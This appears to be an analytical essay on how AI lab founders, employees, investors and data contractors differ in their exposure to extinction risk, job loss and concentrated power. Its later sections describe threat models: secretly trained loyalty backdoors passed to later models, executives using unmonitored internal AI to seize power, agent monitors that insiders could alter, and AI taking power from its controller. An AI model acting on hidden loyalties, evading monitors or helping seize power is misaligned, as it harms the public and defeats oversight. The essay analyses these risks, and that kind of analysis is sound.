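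So money could still be a strong motive for a founder who gains as much from each doubling of her fortune as from the last. But if her risk aversion is anywhere near 2, a few hundred million dollars has already given her almost all the benefit she can get from money. If such a founder believed her work had a 10% chance of killing her and carried on anyway, money would explain very little of that decision.

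### Reasons other than money

A 10% risk breaks even if success makes the rest of a person's life about 11% better (1 divided by 0.9), whatever the source of the improvement. With a risk aversion of 2, money can't improve a rich founder's life that much, but other things might.

Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. With a risk aversion of 2, the extinction risk worth taking rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra consumption adds little once utility nears its ceiling, but each extra year of life adds its full value.

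The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets a much higher number. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy 20-year-olds die each year, and at that rate people would live around 1,400 years on average. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of death is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

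That figure is easy to misuse because it covers only people who are already alive, gives a person's thousandth year the same weight as their next one, and leaves out the option of waiting. It also depends on medicine that nobody has invented. If AI added only 20 years to the average person's life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Age matters more when the gain in lifespan is modest. For another 20 years of life, a 30-year-old engineer with 50 years left would accept a 29% risk, while a 60-year-old investor with 25 years left would accept 44%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people have the most reason to want superintelligence soon. He also concludes that people who are comfortable and secure lose less by waiting, and most founders are in that group.

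Developers can usually wait, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long they should. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years to test the finished system before deploying it. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. If a year's delay would raise the chance of a safe launch by more than that proportion, waiting improves that person's odds of living to see the benefits. A healthy founder in her forties has well under a 1% chance of dying in a given year, so she should wait even for a small improvement in safety. A hope of living for centuries would explain why she wants someone to build superintelligence, but not why she would hurry.

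Bostrom finds that when life after a successful AI launch would be enormously better than life now, people who care more about the near future than the distant future have a reason to launch earlier. But plenty of people in the age group that should be impatient feel the opposite. Olle Häggström, who is 58, for example, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

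Status is harder to quantify. Bostrom mentions glory and influence alongside profit as personal reasons to want AI sooner. A founder with $10 billion can buy almost anything, but not the status of having built the first superintelligence. If she valued that status at a ninth of everything else in her life, it would justify a 10% risk even if she made no more money.

Concern for other people can lower a founder's break-even risk, depending on who those people are. Suppose she cares about her husband and children as much as herself, and they share her fortune. They would all die in a catastrophe and all gain from success, so the ratio in the formula stays the same. (The size of the population drops out of Jones's model for the same reason.) Her break-even risk falls if she cares about people who would die in a catastrophe but get none of the money. If their survival matters to her as much as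 her own present life, her break-even risk for a thousandfold gain drops from 54% to 37% with log utility, and from 14% to 8% with a risk aversion of 2. If she also expects AI to cure those people's diseases, her break-even risk goes back up.

### When other people add to the risk

The calculations so far assume that the risk disappears if the founder stops, but in Tan's race model a rival deploys anyway. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI would not be the only creator of this technology and that others would leave out some of OpenAI's safety limits (Fortune, 2023).

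If rivals create a 10% risk of extinction whatever the founder does, and her own lab raises the total to 12%, she is choosing between an 88% chance of a better life and a 90% chance of her present one. Success has to improve her life by only 2.3% for the lab to be worth running. If stopping would remove the whole 12% risk, success would have to improve her life by 13.6%.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, argues more generally that people who badly want humanity to survive may still add to the danger, because each person's contribution is small and most of the harm falls on others. Grace imagines someone choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. The client believes that handing resources to such AI systems is slowly disempowering humanity, but hiring one more makes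 almost no difference, and hiring the human costs $9,900 more.

The argument fits most employees at AI labs. An engineer who would lose $500,000 in options by resigning might believe that her employer's work could kill her. If she values her life at $10 million, resigning makes sense on selfish grounds only if it lowers her chance of death by at least five percentage points. One engineer leaving a company of 5,300 people will not lower it that much. She may still resign on principle, or because she thinks others will follow her.

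It fits small investors even better. Someone who sells $10,000 of Amazon shares to protest against Anthropic has no detectable effect on what Anthropic trains.

The argument that one company adds little to the total risk is much less convincing for a leading lab. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and if one of them causes a quarter of a 10% risk, its share is 2.5 percentage points. A founder with a risk aversion of 2 whose fortune is already secure should not accept a risk anywhere near that large to double it.

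Grace's other example is closer to this case. Someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet thinks there is a 1% chance that it will destroy humanity. Calling off the project would be a huge setback to their career. If the setback amounts to a tenth of what the career is worth to them, they will stop only if they value humanity's future more than ten times as much as the career. Grace supposes that they do not, so they deploy.

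A lab that accepts a 1% risk on each of ten releases runs a total risk of nearly 10%, even though the risk of each release seems small. The people who run the lab can foresee that total.

When the leading lab stops, safety researchers gain some time, even if only months, because nobody else has an equivalent system yet. Stopping may achieve little at a lab in fifth place, since its customers and researchers would move to a rival. The founder's influence is greatest before a release, because she can postpone it without closing the company.

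### Catastrophes that some people survive

Wealth protects people less from extinction than from smaller catastrophes. Business Insider reported that Altman, who had previously talked about his preparations for disaster, told a Wall Street Journal event that he had "structures" but no bunker, and that none of it would help "if AGI goes wrong".

An AI system could also cause a disaster that leaves many people alive, perhaps by helping someone design a pathogen or by shutting down power grids. A person's risk of death is then the chance that the disaster happens multiplied by the chance of dying if it does. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill one in five people living normally but only one in twenty of those who can isolate in a well-stocked shelter. An engineer without a shelter faces a 2% risk of death, and a founder with one faces 0.5%. If they discuss whether to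 release a model that might help people make pathogens, the founder has a quarter as much reason to fear for her own life.

Some people with power over AI labs have paid for this kind of protection. Mark Zuckerberg, who casts most of the votes at Meta, owns more than 2,300 acres on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, Fortune reported in 2026. The ranch reportedly includes a 5,000-square-foot underground shelter. According to TIME, Wired found planning documents that showed the shelter with its own energy and food supplies and a metal door filled with concrete. Zuckerberg has called it a little shelter, essentially like a basement, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

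Altman's preparations were cheaper. Fortune reports that he told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, water, gas masks and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from some radiation, along with land he could fly to in Big Sur, on the Californian coast. He had also arranged with the investor Peter Thiel to fly to Thiel's property in New Zealand if society collapsed, according to a Guardian account quoted by the finance blogger Skinner (2025). Altman may have dropped these plans since.

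Investors have also planned for collapse. Longreads (2017) reproduces a passage from The New Yorker in which Tim Chang, a managing director at the venture capital firm Mayfield Fund, described dinners where a group in Silicon Valley compared backup plans. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, Douglas Rushkoff recalls being hired to talk to five very rich men from tech investing and hedge funds about the future of technology. He says they were more interested in whether New Zealand or Alaska would be safer.

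These cases show what people can buy, but they are weak evidence of what people expect, because a remote house can also be a holiday home and most of the accounts predate ChatGPT.

Employees can afford some of this. Skinner says that seven Silicon Valley entrepreneurs bought bunkers for New Zealand between 2015 and 2017 at an average price of $3 million. Hill estimates that about half of Anthropic's staff hold more than $10 million in equity, so many of them could afford a bunker once they can sell enough shares. Medical preparations can cost less. Longreads jokes that anyone preparing for the apocalypse should get laser eye surgery now, because new glasses may be impossible to find. A contractor earning $2 an hour cannot afford the surgery and may struggle to store a month's food.

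A lab could also protect its employees directly. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his researchers that the company would build a bunker before releasing AGI and that going in would be optional. The story comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as reported in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025). Sutskever thought the scientists would need protection because governments would badly want the technology. It isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI ever drew up plans, and he left the following year. A bunker for the scientists would not have protected OpenAI's data workers in Kenya.

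### Why a shelter may not help for long

Getting to a shelter is the first difficulty. A founder who works in San Francisco needs enough warning, a working airport and a pilot willing to leave his own family behind. If the danger is a new virus, she may carry it into the shelter.

Once she arrives, she depends on other people for goods and services. Solar panels can supply power for years, but antibiotics expire, pumps break, and it is hard to keep a dentist on hand. Private medical care is especially vulnerable, because even an expensive clinic relies on hospitals for intensive care and on ordinary factories for drugs.

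The founder's money may not last either. Her shares and bank deposits are valuable because courts and banks enforce her claim to them. Without those institutions, she would have a store of food and armed guards she could not pay. The Independent quotes Rushkoff's objection that "successful prepping is a team sport". Neighbours who trust one another can share skills and take turns keeping watch, whereas a stranger who flies in with a fortune has to earn that trust during the emergency.

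Fame makes it harder to hide. Workers on Zuckerberg's ranch reportedly must sign non-disclosure agreements, yet newspapers around the world have described the shelter. In April 2026, according to Fortune, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in the middle of the night and threatened to burn down an OpenAI office. If AI caused a disaster, angry survivors would be far more likely to know the names of the people who ran the labs than those of the engineers.

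A shelter would help a founder most in an emergency that lasts weeks or months and leaves the economy otherwise intact, such as a pandemic that ends when a vaccine arrives. In a collapse that lasts for years, her only advantage over her engineers might be a better chance of surviving the first winter.

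## Comparing exposure to job loss and unequal gains

Almost everyone at a lab would lose something in a catastrophe, but automation can cut one person's income and multiply another's wealth in the same year. How automation affects people who work for a lab depends mostly on whether they own shares in it.

### How equity insures against lost wages

Suppose a bank replaces half its analysts with an AI system. Those analysts lose their wages, and the bank pays part of what it saves to the lab that built the system. The lab's profits and share price rise. An analyst who owned enough of the lab's shares could gain more from them than she lost in wages.

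An engineer at an AI lab who receives shares as part of her pay has some insurance against AI reducing her wages. If AI learns to do her job, her wages may fall, but the same progress should make her shares more valuable. This insurance only works if her own lab profits from AI. If a rival's system replaces her and the rival takes her employer's customers, she loses both her wages and her equity. Financial advisers usually warn people against keeping their savings in their employer's stock because they could lose both at once.

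A contractor who expects to earn $600,000 over the next ten years would lose $300,000 if wages halved. If lab shares tripled at the same time, each dollar of shares would gain $2, so she would need $150,000 of shares to offset the loss, or 25 cents of shares for each dollar of expected wages.

Now that Anthropic is listed, he could in principle buy them. But $150,000 is two and a half years of his pay, and if the shares fell by 80%, he would lose $120,000. He would be risking savings that he probably doesn't have, whereas the engineer is risking shares that her employer gave her.

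Labs could pay contractors partly in shares, but most data workers are hired through other companies. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that the Dutch research centre SOMO found almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Some intermediaries employ their workers, while others pay them by the task as independent contractors. A lab's stock plan normally covers neither group.

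### A ten-year example

This comparison covers four hypothetical people over ten years. An employee expects $5 million in wages and owns $10 million in lab shares. A contractor expects $600,000 in wages. A founder has $20 billion in lab shares, roughly what each of Anthropic's founders holds. An investor has a $1 billion portfolio with 5% in AI labs. The figures exclude tax, interest and spending, and the other 95% of the investor's portfolio is assumed to keep the same value.

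| Person | Starting total | Wages halve, lab shares triple | Lab shares fall 80%, wages unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | $20 billion | $60 billion (+200%) | $4 billion (−80%) |
| Investor | $1 billion | $1.1 billion (+10%) | $960 million (−4%) |
| Employee | $15 million | $32.5 million (+117%) | $7 million (−53%) |
| Contractor | $600,000 | $300,000 (−50%) | $600,000 (no change) |

When wages halve, the employee loses $2.5 million in pay but gains $20 million on her shares. This is the better of the two outcomes for her and the worse one for the contractor. If the two are equally likely, she can expect to gain 32% on average, while he can expect to lose 25%. The chance of a crash would have to exceed about 69% before she could expect to lose money on average. So the shared-fate argument is no reassurance about job loss, because an employee can expect AI to take her own job and still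 have a good financial reason to build it.

The founder loses the largest percentage when the shares fall, but he still has $4 billion. He could spend 3% of that, or $120 million, each year. The contractor's 50% loss leaves him with $30,000 a year. Founders remain very rich in both outcomes, so neither would force them to live differently.

The employee is less secure than she appears in the table. If the lab lays her off while half her equity is unvested, she would normally lose that half, and her 117% gain would shrink to 17%. If a rival wins, and her wages halve and her lab's shares fall by 80%, she would lose 70% but still have $4.5 million, more than seven times what the contractor earns when nothing goes wrong for him.

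### Job losses so far

Lab employees have had little need for this insurance yet. Anthropic had just over 800 employees around the time of its 2025 buyback, The Decoder reported, and 5,300 when it listed. The documented job losses are among data workers, though AI isn't always the cause.

On 16 April 2026 Sama, the outsourcing company whose Kenyan workers had labelled text for OpenAI, gave redundancy notice to 1,108 workers in Nairobi. Most of them worked on a contract that Meta had decided to end, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). Sama said client programmes evolve. A worker whom Arends calls Grace gave a different explanation. In February a Swedish newspaper published an exposé on intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses, which Sama's workers helped to label. Grace said Meta emptied the work queues that same night.

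Neither explanation involves automation. There was no particular reason for Meta's share price to rise when the company dropped a supplier, so even a worker who held Meta shares would not have gained on them. But someone with savings from past share sales can get through a layoff whatever its cause, and Grace's colleagues had no shares to sell.

Contractors on the better-paid platforms can lose work just as suddenly. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a writer given the pseudonym Katya. AI had automated much of her field, content marketing, and she took a job with Mercor writing model answers for a chatbot. Several hundred people were working on the project. Mercor paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for the deposit on a flat. Mercor's valuation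 had reached $10 billion the year before, which made its three founders the youngest self-made billionaires in the world.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training time and sudden loss of access to work among US data workers' complaints.

The wider tech industry cut 78,557 jobs between January and April 2026, and 37,638 of those cuts (47.9%) were attributed to AI and automation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees*. That percentage is probably too high. Companies that hired too many people have a reason to blame AI for layoffs, and Altman has said that some "AI washing" happens. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the outsourcing company Cognizant, expected companies to need another six months to a year to see real productivity gains from AI. Meanwhile,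 IBM reportedly tripled its entry-level hiring in 2026.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over five years. On average, the specialists put the chance of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment above 10%, even with practical precautions in place. They also judged developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI's risks, and users and the public most vulnerable to them.

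That survey's definition of "catastrophic" is broad enough to include a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which unemployment could cause fairly easily. Tom's Hardware mentions an MIT simulation in which AI could replace nearly 12% of the US workforce. Those workers earn nearly $1.2 trillion in total, and losing about a twelfth of that would reach the survey's threshold.

### What the founders' pledges change

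It may seem unfair to say that founders profit from automation if they give most of their wealth away. The 80% of their equity that Anthropic's founders have pledged is worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

Nobody can enforce these pledges. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. Critics cited by Fortune (2026) say that most signers of an earlier promise, the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people publicly promise to give away most of their wealth, have not yet done so. That pledge does allow them to wait and leave the money in their wills. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press, in a story carried by KSL, that few tech executives have "actually managed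 to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

Two early investors in Anthropic, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, went further than a pledge by moving their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. A founder could do something similar once the lock-up allows it, which would give outsiders much better evidence of his intentions.

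If the founder in the ten-year example keeps his promise to give away 80% of his fortune, his $20 billion becomes $4 billion, the same amount he would have after the crash. If the lab succeeds and the shares triple first, he keeps $12 billion, so his personal fortune still triples. The pledge makes his stake smaller, but he still has a reason to want the share price to rise.

A giving pledge may also leave the founder in charge of the money. Founders could fulfil their pledges through private foundations or donor-advised funds, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). A donor who puts shares in a donor-advised fund cannot take them back, but he recommends where the money goes, and no rule requires the fund to pay out a minimum each year. He cannot spend the money on himself, but he can still favour AI safety research over retraining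 for call-centre workers. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, warns in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that charities tend to change their programmes to suit "where the money is".

The founders' power over Anthropic depends even less on keeping their wealth. Sataua reports that a founder remains a member of Founder LLC, which casts 50.1% of general votes, as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. For Dario Amodei, that would be about $400 million of shares at the offer price. He could give away the other 98% and still have one of the seven votes.

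### Matched donations from employees

About half of Anthropic's staff are in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they donate. It gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each one pledged by newer employees. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion at $95 a share. If those figures are right and every pledge is matched at one of these two rates, about two-thirds of the pledged stock gets the three-to-one match.

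The matching terms widen the gap between what early and late employees can direct to their chosen causes. Suppose a researcher who joined early pledges $25 million of shares and a recent hire pledges $1 million. With the match, the researcher's causes receive $100 million and the recent hire's receive $2 million. The researcher pledged 25 times as much but directs 50 times as much.

The scheme is firmer than the founders' pledges, at least on the company's side. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The number it hands over still depends on employees following through. The matching shares are Class N stock, which carries no ordinary votes, so the scheme could make charities large shareholders in Anthropic without giving them much say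 in what the company does.

Generous employees may care more about the share price than their colleagues do. Someone who has pledged 100,000 shares at the higher rate gains $400,000 for her causes each time the price rises by a dollar. If those causes save lives, she might feel worse about a fall in the price than a colleague who wanted the money for a bigger house.

### Could the gains reach everyone else?

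Optimists argue that shareholders don't have to be the only winners. Governments could spread ownership of AI companies widely or tax the gains, and competition could make AI services so cheap that everyone benefits.

Some in the AI industry support broad public ownership. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Musk has recommended that Anthropic give shares directly to the public.

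Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth $70 billion at the offer price, and may make payments to groups whose jobs AI has affected. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund and chose to keep control of its decisions. Unlike a charitable foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum amount each year. Wolfolds also points out that it may be hard to identify the people AI has affected, and the dispute over "AI washing" suggests she is right.

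One lab's shares could not insure a whole country. Dividing the fund's shares equally among about 340 million Americans would give each of them two and a half shares, worth $207. Dividing up all of Anthropic, at its offer valuation of about $1.5 trillion, would give them about $4,400 each, while the contractor in the example needs $150,000. A public fund would have to own a large part of the economy to replace lost wages on that scale, which is a good reason for OpenAI's proposal to cover many companies. Owning shares also doesn't give the public control of a company. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that Anthropic's public shareholders have "zero voice" in how it is run. That is a slight exaggeration, since their shares carry votes, but the founders can outvote them.

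Cheap services could spread the gains much further. In Katja Grace's example of the $100 AI lawyer, the client saves $9,900 and the lab receives at most $100. If most uses of AI look like that, customers will gain far more than shareholders. Competition that keeps prices low would also hold down the labs' profits, so founders could be disappointed even if the public does well.

The contractor is a customer too, but lower prices may not make up for his lost wages. Suppose he used to spend $60,000 a year, 30% of it on services that AI makes free. His old standard of living now costs $42,000, but he now earns only $30,000. He would still have to cut back on rent, food or something else that AI has not made cheaper.

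Taxes could close that gap. A 25% tax on the founder's $40 billion gain would raise $10 billion, enough to replace the lost wages of 33,000 such contractors for all ten years. A founder can't revoke a tax as he can a pledge, and elected officials decide how to spend the money. But governments usually tax gains on shares only when the owner sells, so a founder who keeps his shares can put off paying for decades. If he donates them instead, American law generally spares him the tax on the gain, so some of the money that founders give away would otherwise have gone to the government.

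Charity can reach some people whom tax-funded benefits from the US government probably would not, such as laid-off data workers in Nairobi. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months preparing for a rise in donations and has secured funding to supply many more phones. It could pay these workers if Anthropic's newly rich donors choose to fund it.

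## Comparing exposure to concentrated power

A government can tax a founder's gains only if it is strong enough to make the founder pay. Governments get that strength from the many people who work for them, such as soldiers, police officers and tax collectors, and any of those people can refuse an order. Advanced AI might do their jobs, which would let a few people do what once required the cooperation of many. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme case in which one country, one company or even one person ends up with almost all the power in the world.

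### How a few people could take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about AI that replaces human staff, AI that is loyal to one person, and leaders who have exclusive access to the strongest models.

An ordinary coup needs the help of many officers and officials, and any of them might refuse or warn someone. Suppose each has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them go along is less than 1% with 500 conspirators, but about 95% with five conspirators and a lot of AI.

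Replacing people with AI could also concentrate power without anyone plotting to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government cannot antagonise its own police and soldiers too much, since they can refuse orders or let someone else overthrow it. If AI did most of their work, the government would have less reason to care what they thought. AI surveillance might also let it break up protests before they grew.

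A would-be dictator gains nothing from replacing soldiers with AI if the AI refuses orders as often as they did. He needs systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law. The head of an army or a company might demand such loyalty openly, or an insider might secretly train it into a model that otherwise behaves normally. If that model helped build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

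Exclusive access matters because labs use new models internally before they release them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted use of their company's next system. Without oversight, they gradually start using it to gain power for themselves. Nobody outside the company has an equally capable system to help detect or resist them.

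Even a short lead could be enough to concentrate power if AI makes growth accelerate. Suppose two groups follow the same growth curve, on which output doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3. A group that is three months ahead starts out producing 19% more than its rival. Eighteen months later it produces twice as much, though it is still only three months ahead.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could use AI to seize power soon. Armies still consist mostly of people, several labs have models of similar strength, and other countries would resist. The would-be ruler also has to trust AI systems that he cannot fully check. Once he has pushed aside the humans who could stop those systems, the systems might take power from him. Fear of this gives a leader a selfish reason for restraint, unless he is confident that his AI will obey him.

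### Founders and chief executives

Founders and chief executives are the most likely to gain from concentrated power, because they already decide who may use the strongest models and for what. Their shareholdings matter much less here than they do for unequal economic gains. Altman, who testified in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, could gain as much power as a founder with $20 billion in stock. A rich founder also has more reason to want power than more money, since he cannot simply buy control of a government.

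A few employees might also gain from concentrated power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes researchers who share in an executive's power because they have access to the model, regardless of how much equity they own. An engineer who controls the security of a lab's internal systems could be better placed than a chief financial officer with a billion dollars in options.

Leaders are also exposed to one another's power. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic, where seven founders share the controlling vote, with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. Sharing the vote makes it harder for one founder to take over the company legally, but it does not determine whom the AI obeys. If one founder secretly had systems loyal to no one else, that founder would no longer need the other six, who would be among the few people able to intervene. All seven therefore have a strong personal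 reason to want checks that would reveal a hidden loyalty, even if they trust themselves with power.

A hired chief executive such as Hassabis is easier to dismiss than a founder with a controlling vote. The risk of dismissal restrains him only while the people who can dismiss him can also take away his access to the lab's AI systems.

### The threat to leave

Employees can restrain their leaders by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. The threat works because a lab cannot build models without researchers, though that may change.

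Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where a person gives a high-level instruction, Claude does most of the task, and a human supervises. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

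Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on Slack messages and other internal records, so the 26% figure is too high if Claude tends to overrate its own contribution. The figure also measures how Anthropic does the work, not how easily it could manage without its staff, because a task that Claude leads still stops if nobody supervises it.

Outside researchers found that people still matter a lot. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from August to October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. But researchers said they used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous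 work would soon matter more. In an informal Slack poll, some staff thought the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, but the poll still matters because employees who feel replaceable may be less willing to threaten to leave.

Automation can increase some employees' power before removing it. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work, including 10 hours of reviews that only people can do. If AI does the other 90 hours' work almost instantly, the lab can finish ten projects in the time that one used to take. A reviewer who refuses to work then holds up ten times as much research. The colleagues who used to do the other 90 hours lose most of their influence, and the reviewers will lose theirs too if AI learns to review.

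Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the lower ratio, 53 people could do what its 5,300 employees do now. A leader facing a mass resignation would need to keep only 1% of the staff to continue at today's pace. The lab might still fall behind a rival whose staff had stayed, so the threat of resignation would give employees some leverage, but a leader with a large head start could ignore it. Employees who want binding limits on their leaders have a better chance of getting them while the lab still needs most of its staff.

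Staff also witness what a lab's leaders do. In August Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time, nearly six for every employee. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that it blocked about one decision in 47,000. According to Mint, a separate system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious to people. These checks may be a sensible way to catch misbehaving agents, but they might not catch an executive who misuses agents and can also change what the monitor looks for. If 30,000 human researchers were doing the work instead, they would be likely to talk about the misuse.

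### Investors and ordinary staff

Investors could do very well if power concentrates only in business. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a leading company could turn a temporary advantage into lasting dominance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping regulation in its favour. If this made Anthropic ten times as valuable, Amazon's stake would be worth about $1.6 trillion.

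But if a lab's leaders no longer had to obey courts, they would not have to pay dividends either. Investors can lose out long before that. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its leaders may make decisions that "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", and Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes to oppose such decisions.

Amazon and Google have more influence over Anthropic as suppliers than as shareholders, because Anthropic cannot train large models without computing power. They could refuse to renew a contract or, in an emergency, cut off access to their data centres. This influence would shrink if Anthropic built enough data centres of its own. It also protects the public only if the suppliers object to what the lab is doing, and Google may not, since it is building advanced AI itself.

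Most employees who hold equity would be in the same position as small investors. An engineer with $10 million in shares can buy a house in another country, but her wealth gives her no way to resist a government that has automated its police.

Ordinary staff are in much the same position as the public. They don't control the models, and a contractor who labels data loses his bargaining power once AI can label it instead. An American contractor can at least vote for politicians who promise to regulate the labs, but a data worker in Nairobi can't, and Kenya's government has little power over labs based in the United States.

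### Would a state move against the leaders first?

Leaders arguably have the most to fear. They are few, famous and easy to find, so a government that wanted or feared their technology would target them before it targeted their engineers.

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense provides some evidence. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations failed in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. He issued the formal decision four days later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The label lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on department work. Other federal agencies can still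 buy it.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded in August that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In September an appeals court in Washington, considering a designation under a different law, sided with the Pentagon two to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think that openly enforcing restrictions made a contractor a supply chain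 risk.

In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

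The dispute is good evidence that a government will punish a lab whose leaders refuse its terms, but much weaker evidence that the leaders themselves are in danger. Nobody arrested Amodei, removed him from his job or took his shares, and in November he sold about $280 million of them. If the label had reduced Anthropic's share price by 10%, he would have lost about $2 billion on paper and an engineer with $10 million of shares would have lost $1 million, but both would still have been rich.

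Amodei could also have ended the dispute by accepting the department's terms, but the people the department might then have watched would have had no such choice. Fear of the state could make a leader more dangerous to the public, because a leader who cared only about his own safety would usually do what the government wanted, even if this helped officials concentrate power.

The Pentagon dispute was about a contract, and a government would treat a lab far more harshly if it thought the lab might overthrow it. In 2003 Russia arrested the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, who had funded opposition parties. He spent ten years in prison. Lab leaders are probably more likely than their employees to be punished like this. But they also have more to gain, since few other people at a lab have any chance of ending up in charge.

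The appeals judges had a different worry about power, that a company could change how the military's software behaves after the military comes to depend on it. Judge Lin found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Even so, a company that trains an AI model keeps a kind of influence over its customers that a rifle seller does not have.

### Who could enforce the labs' promises?

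OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In June 2026 Altman argued that a few companies or governments should not control AI and that access should be broad, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation could remove directors who ignored the charter, although Altman has sat on both boards. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene if the foundation abandoned its charitable purpose, but they would struggle to prove that a particular use concentrated power "unduly". OpenAI could also give everyone access to ChatGPT while a few of its executives kept a much stronger model for themselves.

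A company can withdraw a promise. Google's AI principles once ruled out weapons and surveillance that broke international norms, but Google deleted that commitment in February 2025, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop it.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document that describes how it wants the model to behave. Claude is meant to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and so act as a check, as soldiers and officials do when they refuse orders. This could stop a customer or a junior employee. But the people who train Claude can train it differently, so the commitment binds Anthropic's leaders only if someone else can verify which version they are using.

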